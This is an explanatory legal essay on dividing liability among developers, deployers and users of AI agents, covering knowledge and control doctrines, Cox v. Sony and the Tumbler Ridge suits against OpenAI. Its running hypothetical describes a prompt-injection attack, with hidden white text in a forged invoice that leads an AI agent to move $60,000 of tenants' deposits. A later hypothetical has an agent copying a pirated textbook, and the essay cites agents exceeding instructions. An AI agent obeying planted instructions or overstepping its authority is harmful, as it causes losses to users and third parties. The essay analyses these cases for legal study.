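# Who Knew What: Allocating Legal Blame for the Actions of AI Agents

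## The chain of actors, and what the law means by knowledge and control

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions in several steps, with tools, towards a goal. It can read email, run code, fill in forms or move money, and it usually works out the steps itself. When one of those steps harms somebody, there are normally several parties the injured person might sue: the company that built the system, the business that deployed it, and the person who gave it the task. Courts have long had rules for dividing blame among people who each played some part in a harm. Most of these rules depend on what each party knew and could control, and with an AI agent, that knowledge and control are often split among several companies.

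The law here is unsettled. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, says it is uncertain whether existing liability rules can deal with the harms, partly because responsibility is spread across so many companies and people. American courts have decided few cases specifically about AI agents, so lawyers reason from older cases about things such as deep fryers, parcels and dogs.

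### Developer, deployer, user

A hypothetical case helps distinguish the parties. A property manager uses an AI agent to pay bills. One forged invoice contains an instruction, in white text on a white background, to move everything in the tenants' deposit account to a new payee. The agent treats the hidden text as a command and transfers $60,000. The tenants had never heard of the agent.

The developer is the company that builds or trains the model or the AI agent. The deployer is the business that configures the agent and puts it into use, here a firm that sells accounting software. The user is the person who gives the agent its task, here the property manager. One company can be both developer and deployer if it sells its own finished product. The terms also vary between legal texts. Some American bills use "operator" for the deployer, while the EU's AI Act uses "provider" for the developer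 and "deployer" for businesses that would count here as users.

Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, describe how knowledge is split among developers, deployers and users, so that none of them has all of it. Developers know the limits and failure modes of their models but not how people will use them. Deployers adapt the model to the setting where the harm happens, but they are often smaller and less technically capable than the developer. Users understand best what they will do with the system and what is at stake if it fails, but they may know nothing about faults introduced earlier in the chain.

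An AI agent adds a complication because its user sets the goal but the system picks the means. Reed and colleagues call this goal autonomy for the human and solution autonomy for the machine. The property manager, for example, asked the agent to pay bills but did not choose the payee.

### Why nobody sues the AI agent

A lawsuit needs a defendant who can owe a duty and pay a judgment. US law doesn't recognise AI systems as legal persons (*It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood*, guest commentary in AI Frontiers, 2026), and four states (Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee) have passed laws to keep it that way. Utah's statute forbids any governmental entity to recognise legal personhood in artificial intelligence (Utah Legislature, 2024). The same list includes land, bodies of water and atmospheric gases.

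The commentary argues that such bans are premature. It cites the researchers Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, who think that letting advanced AI systems own property and make contracts could be useful, because a system with its own assets would have something to lose. But it concedes that badly drafted personhood laws could let the companies behind the system avoid liability. For now the bans change little, since AI systems had no rights or duties to begin with.

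The word "agent" is misleading here. In agency law, an agent is a person who acts for another person, the principal, and under the principal's control. A computer program is not a person, so on the traditional view it cannot be a legal agent and is instead an instrument of whoever uses it, however much it decides along the way.

That leaves the humans and companies, who may still try to blame the machine. Monash Lens' *The rise of the 'machine defendant'* explains that a creator could argue that the damage was not reasonably foreseeable, or that the AI's unexpected act broke the chain of causation between the creator's conduct and the loss. In California, section 1714.46 of the Civil Code, reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI from pleading that it caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still present evidence about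 causation and foreseeability under the same section, so they may have a defence that nobody could have foreseen the harm, which is an argument about knowledge.

### The ladder of mental states

Lawyers rank states of mind by how blameworthy they are. The clearest examples come from criminal law, which usually requires a more blameworthy state of mind than a civil claim for damages does.

The highest level is **purpose**, which means the party wants the wrong to happen. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide for practitioners, gives the example of Backpage.com, a classified ads site. Prosecutors said its staff edited prostitution ads to remove the explicit parts and coached advertisers on getting past the site's moderation. Two executives pleaded guilty, and prosecutors won convictions against three more at trial.

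**Actual knowledge** means that the party was aware of the relevant fact, whether or not it wanted the result. In 2014 the US Department of Justice indicted FedEx for carrying parcels for illegal online pharmacies, alleging that the company kept shipping after several warnings from officials. FedEx treated the pharmacies like any other customer, so the charge amounted to knowledge without purpose. The government dropped the case four days into the trial without explaining why. Just Security concludes from this and similar cases that knowledge, even combined with indifference, is generally not enough to convict someone of helping in another's crime.

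The next level down is **wilful blindness**, which means believing that a fact is highly probable and deliberately avoiding confirmation of it. The leading American authority is *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a Supreme Court patent case. SEB, a French company, had invented a deep fryer whose outside stayed cool. Sunbeam, an American brand, ordered fryers from Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer owned by Global-Tech. Pentalpha bought an SEB fryer in Hong Kong, where the product carried no US patent markings, and copied everything but the cosmetic features. It then hired a lawyer to check whether it was free to sell the design, but did not tell him that it had copied SEB's. The lawyer found no patent that stood in the way.

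SEB sued Pentalpha for inducing others to infringe. There was no direct evidence that Pentalpha had known of the patent before April 1998, when it learned that SEB was suing Sunbeam. The lower court thought it sufficient that Pentalpha had deliberately disregarded a known risk. The Supreme Court found that too loose and required two things:

1. the defendant must itself believe that there is a high probability that the fact exists; and
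2. the defendant must take deliberate actions to avoid learning of it.

Pentalpha lost anyway. A jury could infer the belief from the company's decision to copy a valuable product, and the avoidance from its choice of an unmarked model and its silence towards its own lawyer. The idea dates back at least to an 1899 case, cited by the Court, about a bank officer who certified cheques while purposely keeping himself ignorant of whether the customer had any money.

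Both parts of the test matter for AI agents. Suppose the accounting firm neglects to read the logs of its AI agent's payments. That is careless, perhaps very careless, but it isn't wilful blindness. But if the firm suspects that payments are going astray and switches the logs off so that nobody can confirm it, a jury could find both the belief and the deliberate act.

**Recklessness** is a lower standard, met when a party knows of a substantial and unjustified risk and goes ahead anyway. In California, Marjorie Knoller kept two large dogs that had been involved in some thirty incidents of lunging, biting and threatening. People warned her repeatedly, and she admitted that she was not strong enough to hold the dogs, but she walked them unmuzzled through her apartment building until they killed a neighbour. A jury convicted her of second-degree murder and other charges. Recklessness is harder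 to prove against a company. Indiana prosecuted Ford for reckless homicide over a fatal fire in a Pinto, arguing that executives knew of the fuel tank's flaw and put cost savings first, but the jury acquitted the company.

Under **constructive knowledge**, the law treats a party as knowing what a reasonable party in its place would have known, whatever it actually knew. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) applies this to deployers. It argues that because there are published incidents of AI agents exceeding their instructions and taking irreversible actions, harm of that sort falls within what a deployer "knows or ought to know". On this argument, a deployer that never read about the incidents is in no better position than one that did. A defendant would answer that trouble with other people's systems told it little about its own, and the strength of that answer will depend on how similar the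 systems were.

The lowest level is **no knowledge**, actual or constructive. Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), imagines a technician on Earth steering a vehicle on Mars. A sandstorm hides the ground, each radio signal takes twenty minutes to arrive, and the vehicle falls into a hole. Nobody blames the technician, and society absorbs the loss.

### General and specific knowledge

How much a party knew also depends on how narrowly one describes the fact. A party has general knowledge if it knows that some users or AI agents will do harm, and specific knowledge if it knows which one will, when and how. Any developer of a popular AI agent has general knowledge, because with enough users some misuse is certain, but it may have no specific knowledge until a complaint or an alert arrives.

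In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), a claim under the Antiterrorism Act, the Supreme Court held that a company does not aid and abet a wrong by providing a generic service that bad actors later misuse. Just Security reads the decision as requiring conscious participation in the particular wrong, so it is not enough that a company knows people use its platform for unlawful ends and fails to do more about it.

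Negligence claims, which concern carelessness, can succeed with less knowledge, because the defendant need only have been able to foresee the general kind of harm. The parties would therefore dispute how to describe the harm. The tenants would say that AI agents are known to follow instructions planted in documents. The developer would say that nobody could have predicted this invoice, this account and this sum. Both statements are true, so the court has to decide how broadly to define the harm.

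It also matters when a party learned something. Pentalpha could argue about what it knew in 1997, but it could hardly do so for sales after April 1998, when Sunbeam had told it of the lawsuit. A complaint would similarly change what the accounting firm knows, from the general fact that such things happen to the specific fact that one has happened to a named customer.

### What counts as control

Control can mean the **right to direct**, the authority to tell someone what to do and how to do it. Employers have this right over employees, and it carries liability. Under the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American agency law, an employer is liable for wrongs that employees commit within the scope of their work, as Open Casebook's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* shows. A user has a similar but more limited right over an AI agent, because the user's instructions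 cover the goal and leave out most of the steps.

Control can also mean the **ability to stop** the AI agent. The property manager can end the session, the accounting firm can withdraw the agent's access to the bank, and the developer can cut off the model. But because a bank transfer takes seconds, they may not learn of a problem in time to stop it.

The **power to design** is the power to decide what an AI agent can do, when it must ask permission, and what it shows to the people around it. This power can take away other people's control. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) considers an AI agent that starts other agents to do parts of a job and is designed so that the user cannot see them working. The paper argues that a user's failure to step in should not shift blame off the developer, because that failure is a foreseeable result of the developer's design. It places nearly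 all the blame on the developer when the user is naive. A malicious prompt can count as a new cause that shifts the blame to the user, but the developer may still have to answer for building something so easy to exploit.

### How liability rules use the two ideas

Negligence makes a party pay for harm that it should have foreseen and could have prevented with reasonable care, so constructive knowledge is enough, and control means that it could have taken a precaution. Secondary liability, or liability for someone else's wrong, normally requires some contribution to the wrong and either actual knowledge or wilful blindness, and sometimes intent as well. Its forms include contributory copyright infringement, the issue in *Cox v. Sony*, and aiding and abetting, which bears on the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits against OpenAI. Vicarious liability follows from a relationship of control, whatever the party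 in charge knew. Disputes involving Air Canada, Google and Workday have raised the question of when a business is liable for its systems in a comparable way. Strict liability requires no proof of carelessness or knowledge, so the scholars surveyed in *Acting with AI* (2026) favour it, or product liability, to avoid the inquiry into fault.

If more than one party is liable, someone has to split the bill. Under comparative fault, a jury gives each party a percentage. Say it puts 50% on the developer, 40% on the accounting firm and 10% on the property manager. Their shares of the $60,000 are then $30,000, $24,000 and $6,000. (Had the tenants been careless themselves, their own percentage would come off what they recover.)

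Whether the tenants can collect all of that money depends on a separate rule. Under joint and several liability, they can collect the full $60,000 from any one of the three parties, which can then recover the others' shares from them. Under several liability, each party owes only its own share. If the accounting firm goes bankrupt, the tenants can still collect its $24,000 from the developer under joint and several liability, but they lose it under several liability. States differ on which rule they use, and some mix the two. California keeps joint liability for economic losses such as medical bills and divides damages for pain and suffering by share of fault.

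Section 1714.46, California's provision on autonomous AI, expressly lets a defendant present evidence of others' comparative fault, so each of the three companies in a case like this has a reason to prove what the other two knew.

### When the party that knows is not the party that can act

Matthias named the underlying problem the responsibility gap. He argues that people can be held responsible for an action only if they knew the particular facts around it and could choose among alternatives. Machines that learn while in use undermine both conditions. His example is an office lift that adjusts itself to traffic in the building and one day leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour, at great cost. The lift's maker could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since leaving the factory, and its operators did nothing wrong. Such a machine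 learns by trial and error, so some errors are unavoidable. *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026) describes the gap using two factors, the user's control over the output and the developer's ability to foresee uses and harms. Courts can generally find someone to hold liable if either is strong, but the gap opens when both are weak.

Not everyone thinks the gap is that wide. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, argues that AI agents mostly resemble traditional products and that tort law, the law of civil wrongs, needs only targeted repairs. In medical negligence cases, for instance, courts already have ways of handling the question of whether a different decision would have changed the outcome. Matthias himself allows in a footnote that the maker might still be responsible for selling such lifts without proper warning of the dangers.

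Henry Fraser and Nicolas Suzor (2025), in *Locating fault for AI harms*, propose looking at the conditions that made the system dangerous instead of looking for a single bad output and its technical cause. These conditions include what the system allows people to do, where they use it and how the organisations around it work. Fraser, in *Using existing legal frameworks to ensure AI accountability*, grants that nobody directly foresees or controls an AI's outputs the way a carmaker controls an airbag. But people do control the arrangements under which the AI operates. In the case of the forged invoice, someone decided that the AI agent could pay strangers out of a deposit account without asking, even though no one foresaw the forgery.

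This seems the better way to think about most cases involving AI agents, but it exposes a different difficulty. Reed and colleagues report Fraser and Suzor's view that accountability only makes sense if the responsible party has both knowledge and control. In a chain of companies, the two are often held by different companies. Reed and colleagues explain that a company may keep what it knows about risks to itself, most likely for commercial confidentiality, or may not realise that it has created a risk, or the risk may arise only when two companies' technologies are combined. Matthias worried that nobody knew enough to be blamed, whereas here the knowledge exists but the company that needs it doesn't have it.

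Custers, Lahmann and Scott (2025), in *From liability gaps to liability overlaps*, suggest that a party could have a responsibility to signal a problem without a responsibility to solve it. That would suit a developer that knows of a weakness but cannot see its customers' bank accounts. Custers and colleagues acknowledge that this approach could discourage innovation. Courts would also have to work out the details case by case.

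A knowledge table makes the split visible. For each step of an incident it lists who acted, what they knew and what they could have done. With some dates and facts added, the deposit case looks like this:

| Step | Who acted | What they knew | What they could have done |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 March: releases the AI agent | Developer | Its tests showed that the AI agent sometimes follows instructions hidden in documents. It did not know that anyone would connect it to an account holding deposits. | Reduce the weakness, warn deployers, or make every payment to a new payee wait for approval |
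| 20 August: turns off human approval of payments | Deployer (accounting firm) | Two customers had complained of payments to strangers. It had not seen the developer's tests. | Keep approval on, or suspend the AI agent and look into the complaints |
| 10 September: tells the AI agent to pay the month's invoices, with access to all accounts | User (property manager) | The deposit account held other people's money. It knew nothing of the tests or the complaints. | Keep the deposit account out of the AI agent's reach |

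The developer had actual knowledge, but only of the general kind. The property manager knew what could be lost and had no particular reason to expect trouble, although a court might say that a careful manager keeps deposits away from any automatic payment system. The accounting firm looks worst, because it had two concrete warnings and removed the one safeguard that would have caught the transfer. Even so, it lacked the fact that explained the complaints, which the developer could have supplied in an email. The dates also matter. If both complaints had arrived on 11 September, the day after the money left, the accounting firm would have had no warning of its own to ignore, and the tenants' lawyers would have to argue about what it ought to have known.

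## Cox v. Sony: a provider that knew of infringement and kept serving

The accounting firm in the deposit case left its AI agent running after two complaints. Cox Communications, an American internet provider, also kept providing service after complaints. It received 163,148 notices that its subscribers were sharing copyrighted files, and it kept nearly all of those subscribers connected. A jury awarded the record companies $1 billion, but in March 2026 the Supreme Court reversed, holding that Cox was not liable even though it knew about the infringement. *Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment* concerns only copyright, but it made proof of a service provider's knowledge much less useful to copyright owners, and AI companies were citing it within weeks.

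### The notices, the verdict and the appeals

Sony and other record companies used the firm MarkMonitor to track file sharing in 2013 and 2014. MarkMonitor sent Cox notices, each giving the IP address (the number that identifies an internet connection) from which somebody had shared a file. IPWatchdog's *Supreme Court Reverses $1 Billion Verdict, Rules Cox Not Contributorily Liable* (2026) gives the exact number of notices. Cox had a thirteen-strike policy, which began with polite requests and ended with closing the account. According to law professor Tyler Ochoa's *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, Cox closed 32 accounts for repeat infringement over the two years and hundreds of thousands for unpaid bills.

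Cox had already lost one defence because of this record. Congress offers internet companies a "safe harbour" from copyright claims if they reasonably carry out a policy of cutting off repeat infringers, among other conditions. The Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Virginia, ruled in 2018 that Cox had not done so. Cox therefore had to defend itself under the ordinary rules, though losing the safe harbour did not in itself make it liable.

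The jury found Cox liable for both contributory infringement and vicarious liability, and found that it had acted wilfully. It awarded slightly less than $100,000 for each of 10,017 works. In 2024 the Fourth Circuit upheld contributory infringement, threw out vicarious liability and ordered a new trial on damages. On contributory infringement, the judges pointed to evidence that Cox had traced repeat infringement to particular subscribers, expected it to continue, and kept those subscribers because it wanted their fees.

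All nine Supreme Court justices thought Cox should win, though two had different reasons from the rest. In its formal judgment, the U.S. Supreme Court (2026) also ordered Sony and the other record companies to pay Cox $11,599.75 in costs, mostly for printing.

### The older test: knowledge plus material contribution

A person who copies a protected work without permission is a direct infringer. A person who contributes to someone else's infringement can be secondarily liable, for contributory infringement. For half a century the appeals courts used the definition in *Gershwin Publishing v. Columbia Artists* (1971), under which a defendant was liable if it knew of the infringing activity and induced, caused or materially contributed to it.

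The Supreme Court limited this kind of liability in *Sony v. Universal* (1984), in which film studios sued Sony over the Betamax, an early home video recorder. Sony could be sure that some buyers would infringe, but could not know which. The Court held, by five votes to four, that selling copying equipment is not contributory infringement if it is capable of substantial uses that don't infringe. One such use was recording a programme to watch later. Fred Rogers, the children's television host, testified that he was glad for families to do this with his show.

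Napster, a music-sharing service, knew more than Sony had. Songs passed directly between its users' computers, but Napster kept a central index of them. In 2001 the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for California and other western states, held that Napster could be liable if it learned of specific infringing files, knew or should have known that they were available on its system, and failed to act. Napster shut down because it could not comply with the resulting injunction.

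Grokster and StreamCast, Napster's successors, had no central index, so they could not control the software once people had it. In *MGM v. Grokster* (2005), the Supreme Court still ruled against them, based on their intent. The companies had tried to attract former Napster users, had not tried to filter out infringing files, and sold advertising that brought in more money as use of the software increased. The Court cautioned that the failure to filter would not have been enough without the other evidence.

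Lower courts continued to treat knowledge as a separate basis for liability. In *Perfect 10 v. Amazon* (2007), the Ninth Circuit held that the operator of a computer system could be liable if it actually knew that specific infringing material was available, could take simple measures to prevent further damage, and continued to provide access. This test required more than general knowledge that some users infringe. The record companies had sent Cox a great deal of specific information.

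### The new test: intent, shown in one of two ways

Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for seven justices, held that a service provider is contributorily liable only if it intended people to use its service for infringement. A copyright owner can prove that intent by showing inducement, which means that the provider actively encouraged infringement through specific acts, as Grokster did. Otherwise the owner must show that the service was "tailored to infringement", meaning that it has no substantial or commercially significant lawful use. Internet access has such a use, as the Betamax did. Cox also had not encouraged anyone to infringe. It had sent warnings, suspended service and closed some accounts.

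Thomas relied partly on *Kalem v. Harper* (1911), about a company that filmed scenes from *Ben Hur* and sold the film to distributors. The Court remarked there that a seller does not become an accomplice merely by knowing of a buyer's unlawful plans and being indifferent to them. Kalem still lost because it had advertised the film for the infringing use.

Ochoa objects that the majority set aside decades of appeals court decisions without discussing them. He also thinks it ignored the difference between a product and a service. Sony had nothing more to do with a Betamax after selling it, whereas Cox dealt with its subscribers continually and could learn that a particular one was infringing. In the older cases, courts asked whether a provider then had to stop serving that subscriber. On a literal reading of Thomas's opinion, it does not, however many notices it receives.

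Copyright owners must now look for evidence of intent. Arnold & Porter's *Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Copyright Liability in Cox* (2026), a law firm's analysis, points to product design, marketing and internal communications, and suggests that an AI company could face liability if it promoted infringing uses or built workflows for unauthorised copying. An internal email saying only "our users are pirating books" would be strong evidence that the company knew about the infringement, but weak evidence that it intended it.

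The ruling does not directly change trademark law. Under *Inwood v. Ives* (1982), a supplier is liable if it keeps supplying someone it knows or has reason to know is infringing a trademark. Ochoa points out that this is almost the same standard the Court just rejected for copyright, and he expects defendants to challenge it. For now, a provider may face a greater risk of liability after a complaint if its AI agent designs counterfeit labels than if the agent copies books.

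### What Justice Sotomayor would have kept

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox had neither induced infringement nor tailored its service to it. But she thought the majority had no good reason to limit liability to those two grounds. She would have kept liability for aiding and abetting, which tort law already recognises and which the Court had discussed in *Twitter v. Taamneh*.

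On her account, aiding and abetting also requires intent, but a court can sometimes infer intent from knowledge. If a person acts knowing that a consequence is certain or substantially certain to follow, the law may treat that person as intending it. Specific knowledge would therefore still help to show intent.

Cox avoided liability even under this approach because it did not know enough about who would infringe. Sotomayor gave the example of a family home that had received three notices. Cox would know that somebody was likely to use the connection to infringe again, but not which member of the household, or whether it was a neighbour with the Wi-Fi password. The problem was worse for university housing, hospitals and military bases, and for the regional internet companies that bought access from Cox, some of which had thousands of users.

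The provider of an AI agent could know much more than Cox did. If the agent runs on the provider's servers, a log may connect an account to the instruction, the website visited and the file copied. Two people can share an account, and the provider may not have read the log. But a provider that had read it, and knew that the same user was about to repeat the request, would struggle to use Sotomayor's reason for excusing Cox. Under the majority's test, even this knowledge would not be enough by itself to make the provider liable.

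### Vicarious liability: control plus profit

Vicarious copyright liability does not require knowledge of the infringement. The copyright owner must show that the defendant had the right and ability to supervise the infringing activity and a direct financial interest in it. Courts developed the rule from employers' liability for their employees but have extended it well beyond employment. Ochoa says most courts treat the ability to cut off a user's access as sufficient control.

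The claim against Cox failed because the record companies did not show that Cox profited from its subscribers' infringement. Subscribers paid a flat monthly fee, so Cox would have earned the same if all of them had stopped infringing. The record companies showed that file sharing made up 13% of Cox's traffic, and that customers with twenty or more notices paid higher fees for the extra data they used. The Fourth Circuit was not persuaded, because people also pay for fast connections to stream films legally or play games. It wanted evidence that the chance to infringe had attracted customers or led them to pay more.

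The Supreme Court declined to review the vicarious liability part of the case, so the law on it is unchanged. Ochoa expects copyright owners to rely on it more, perhaps against services that sell advertising. Those services' revenue grows with use, so the flat-fee argument may not help them.

### What has happened to claims against AI companies

Under the older test, Judge Sidney Stein in New York let news publishers' contributory infringement claims against OpenAI go ahead in April 2025. According to IPWatchdog's *New York Judge Keeps Key Aspects of Suit Against OpenAI Alive* (2025), he relied on the publishers' many examples of infringing outputs and on "widely publicized" infringement by users. In December he refused to dismiss a similar claim by the publisher Ziff Davis. *Judge Stein rejects Ziff Davis DMCA claim* (2025), on the blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World, noted that his standard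 of "actual or constructive knowledge" might not survive *Cox*.

*New York Times abandons contributory infringement claim v. OpenAI* (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, 2026) reports that the newspaper gave up its contributory claim after OpenAI asked for judgment based on *Cox*. Concord, a music publisher, had already dropped its secondary claims against Anthropic. In August 2026 Judge Stein permanently dismissed the news publishers' claims that OpenAI and Microsoft had materially contributed to infringement by users. Because the publishers gave up these claims, the outcomes show how their lawyers read *Cox*, but no court in these cases decided a dispute over how it applies to a chatbot.

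The Times also wanted to bring a new claim that Microsoft had built a computing platform specifically to train OpenAI's models on copyrighted work. That sounds more like a service tailored to infringement. But Whitford (2026), in *US judge spares Microsoft expanded AI infringement claims by newspapers*, reports that Judge Stein found no justification for changing the theory so late in the case. Stein therefore did not decide whether the new theory could have succeeded.

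NVIDIA had less success with *Cox*. A group of authors alleged that its NeMo Megatron Framework, a toolkit for building language models, included scripts that downloaded The Pile, a training dataset that contained pirated books. NVIDIA (2026) argued in its brief that the framework was a general-purpose platform with many legitimate uses, and that the authors were really complaining about knowledge and inaction. In May 2026 a federal court in California let the contributory claim proceed on both routes that *Cox* left open. Loeb & Loeb's *Nazemian v. NVIDIA Corporation* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that the judge considered the scripts rather than the whole framework. On the authors' account, the scripts had no purpose except to speed up infringement. Distributing them could also count as inducement, even without advertising.

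This approach could matter a great deal for AI agents. Almost any agent has lawful uses, so its provider will want the court to consider the whole product. A copyright owner will focus on one component, such as a connector to a pirate library, and argue that it has little use except infringement.

Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. sued MiniMax, a Chinese company whose Hailuo AI service makes images and short videos from users' prompts. They alleged that MiniMax had advertised the service with AI-generated pictures of their characters, partly through paid arrangements with Instagram users, and had continued after they wrote to complain. Loeb & Loeb's *Disney Enterprises, Inc. v. Minimax* (2026) reports that the court found these allegations enough to plead inducement. The same studios are suing Midjourney, another image generator, which asked for judgment under *Cox* in July 2026. Law360's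 *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case* reports the studios' response that *Cox* does not protect a company that intentionally promotes infringement. Midjourney replied in August that the studios had not shown "clear" and "affirmative" encouragement, according to MLex's *Midjourney replies, supports of judgment vs. Disney, Warner US copyright claims* (2026).

*Grecco v. Twitter*, a case outside AI, suggests that ignoring notices may still be risky. A photographer alleged that he had sent Twitter, now X, more than 100 takedown notices and that it did nothing. A California court let his claims proceed six days after *Cox*, distinguishing that decision in a footnote because the provider there had at least tried to discourage infringement. Frankfurt Kurnit's *How Courts Are Starting to Apply Cox* (2026) takes the ruling to mean that *Cox* does not protect wilful blindness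 to specific infringement. But a company that received 100 notices was wilfully blind in the *Global-Tech* sense only if it avoided reading them. If it read them, it knew of the infringement, and seven justices have said that knowledge is not enough, so the footnote's distinction may not survive an appeal.

The NVIDIA, MiniMax and Twitter rulings all came at an early stage, when judges assume that the plaintiff's allegations are true.

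### An AI agent that copies a textbook

Suppose a training manager asks an AI agent to find the full text of a particular textbook and put it on the staff website. The agent finds a pirated copy, downloads it and posts it. Suppose also, for the moment, that the law treats the manager as the one who copied the book and the AI agent's provider as someone who helped. (The provider could be the developer, the deployer or one company that is both.) The provider's likely position depends on what else is true:

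| Additional fact | Under knowledge plus material contribution | Under *Cox* |
|---|---|---|
| The provider knows only that some users ask for pirated books | Probably not liable, though a court that accepted constructive knowledge might disagree | Not liable |
| The publisher has sent notices naming this user and this book, and the provider has ignored them | Liable | Not liable on the majority's wording, though *Grecco* might get the claim past an early motion |
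| The provider has answered the notices with warnings but left the account open | Probably liable if it could easily have blocked the request | Not liable |
| The provider advertises the AI agent as a way to get textbooks without paying | Liable | Liable for inducement |
| The provider supplies a script that only fetches books from a pirate library | Liable if it knew of the copying | Liable for a service tailored to infringement, and perhaps for inducement |

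The notices are decisive under the older test but matter very little under *Cox*, even though the provider of an AI agent may have a much milder way to stop infringement than Cox had. Cox could stop a persistent infringer only by cutting off a whole household's internet. An AI agent's provider might block a single website, or refuse to copy a single book, and let the customer keep using the rest of the service.

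Vicarious liability looks more promising for the publisher than it was for Sony. The NVIDIA court dismissed the authors' vicarious claim, with permission to try again, partly because they had shown that NVIDIA controlled its own tools but not what customers did with them. A provider that runs the AI agent on its own servers, however, can usually stop a task or close an account. The publisher would still have to prove a direct financial benefit. If the manager pays a flat monthly subscription, the provider can argue, as Cox did, that it earns the same fee whether or not the customer infringes. If the provider charges for each task, it earns money from the infringing task itself, a closer connection than the extra data charges in *Cox*. A court might still require evidence that free textbooks attracted customers.

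### Whether the provider is the one copying

Cox carried data between other people's computers. Its subscribers chose the files, and their machines made the copies. In the textbook case, the AI agent searched for the book, selected a pirate site, downloaded a copy and put another on the staff website. If it did so on the provider's servers, the provider may be a direct infringer. *Cox* would then be irrelevant, because direct infringement requires neither knowledge nor intent.

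Judge Lee (2026), in *Order Denying Motion to Dismiss*, says that a copyright owner claiming direct infringement must show that it owns the work, that one of its exclusive rights was violated, and that the defendant caused the violation. Two producers of adult films had accused Meta of downloading and sharing their films on BitTorrent, a file-sharing system, to train AI models. Meta replied that employees, contractors or visitors might have used its connections for personal purposes. The judge found the pattern too coordinated for that. On one day in December 2022, connections that the producers attributed to Meta were used to download pornography alongside *Teen Titans Go to the Movies* and *Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles*, which suggested an algorithm searching for the word "teen". She held that the producers had plausibly alleged an organised effort to gather data, whether or not anyone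 had wanted their films in particular. A company can thus face a claim of direct infringement over a file selected by an automated process rather than an employee.

Whether a copyright claim survives can depend on who made the copy. In a case over music by Eminem, the court let the publishers proceed with their direct claim over songs that Meta had allegedly copied and stored in its own music libraries, but dismissed all their secondary claims, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Eight Mile Style, LLC v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026).

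The surviving direct claim in each Meta case did not depend on a customer's request to an AI system. When an AI agent makes a copy at a user's request, its provider can say that the user caused it. Law360's *AI Co. Perplexity Moves To Trim CNN Infringement Suit* reports a similar argument from Perplexity, which runs an AI "answer engine", that it cannot be liable for automated responses to users' prompts. The MiniMax court, however, found it plausible that the company had directly infringed by producing images of the studios' characters at users' request. According to the studios, the images often included costumes, accessories and backgrounds that the prompt had not mentioned.

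Liability should depend partly on how much the user chose. The training manager named the book, much as a Betamax owner chose the programme and pressed record, so there is a fair case for treating the manager as the copier. But suppose the manager had only asked for "a course on welding", and the AI agent had built it from a pirated textbook. The provider's system would then have chosen the book and its source and decided to copy it, which makes it hard to see the provider as a mere conduit. The manager might be liable too, since a direct infringer doesn't need to know that a work is protected, but that would not excuse the provider. If the same software ran entirely on the manager's own computer, the provider would look more like Sony in 1984, with no part in the copying after the sale.

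In *Justices reject billion-dollar judgment for copyright infringement by internet service provider*, Mann expects *Cox* to come up in disputes over "errant AI actors", which nobody designed to stray. *Cox* would help the provider in the welding case against a claim of contributory infringement, because the provider never meant its AI agent to use pirated books. The publisher's better argument would be that the provider itself copied the book, since lack of intent is no defence to that claim.

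## The Tumbler Ridge lawsuits: a user flagged before the crime

Cox knew which internet connections people were using to share files, but often not who was using them. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, knew more about one of its users. In June 2025 its staff reviewed conversations about gun violence in the account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, who lived in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. The company closed the account but did not call the police. On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed her mother and half-brother at home, then five students and a staff member at the local secondary school, and then herself.

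Survivors, bereaved families, the school district and the province have brought 41 lawsuits against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in federal court in California. Their claims include negligence, a defective product, and aiding and abetting, which means knowingly giving substantial help to someone else's wrongful act. ChatGPT was answering questions, not working as an AI agent. But after a user's crime, a company that runs AI agents will face the same question of what legal consequences follow if its staff had already noticed that user.

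### What OpenAI admits and what the plaintiffs allege

OpenAI's fullest account is a letter that its vice president of global policy sent to Canada's AI minister sixteen days after the shooting (O'Leary, 2026). According to the letter, an automated system detected the shooter's account, and human reviewers then considered whether she had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to refer her to the police. OpenAI banned her but saw no "credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold for a referral. After the shooter's name became public, the company discovered that she had opened a second account, which its system for catching banned users had missed.

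In the first seven federal suits, filed in April 2026, the plaintiffs alleged that OpenAI's safety team had urged management to notify the authorities and that management had refused, according to Michigan Public's *Families sue OpenAI over Canadian mass shooter's use of ChatGPT* (2026). Thirty more complaints followed in September. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports the new allegation that the global affairs team, which handles public relations and is led by Chris Lehane, overruled the safety team's recommendation, and that Altman ratified the decision. One complaint makes this claim "on information and belief", which means that the plaintiff believes it but cannot yet prove it first-hand.

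Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane had taken part. He said the investigators report to him, and he denied that public relations played any role. In the statement Bond quotes, he did not say whether reviewers recommended calling the police.

A knowledge table for OpenAI therefore needs an extra column:

| Step, and who acted | What they knew | What they could have done | Admitted or alleged |
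|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025: an automated system flags the account | The conversations appeared to break OpenAI's rules. The system's label was "gun violence activity and planning". | Pass the account to human reviewers, as happened | Flag admitted; wording of the label alleged |
| June 2025: the safety team reviews the conversations | The reviewers saw a credible threat of gun violence against real people | Recommend a call to the police | Review admitted; the reviewers' conclusion and recommendation alleged |
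| June 2025: OpenAI decides not to call the police | The company saw no credible and imminent planning. On the plaintiffs' account, its leaders knew that their own reviewers disagreed. | Call the Royal Canadian Mounted Police | Decision admitted; the overruling alleged; Lehane's part denied |
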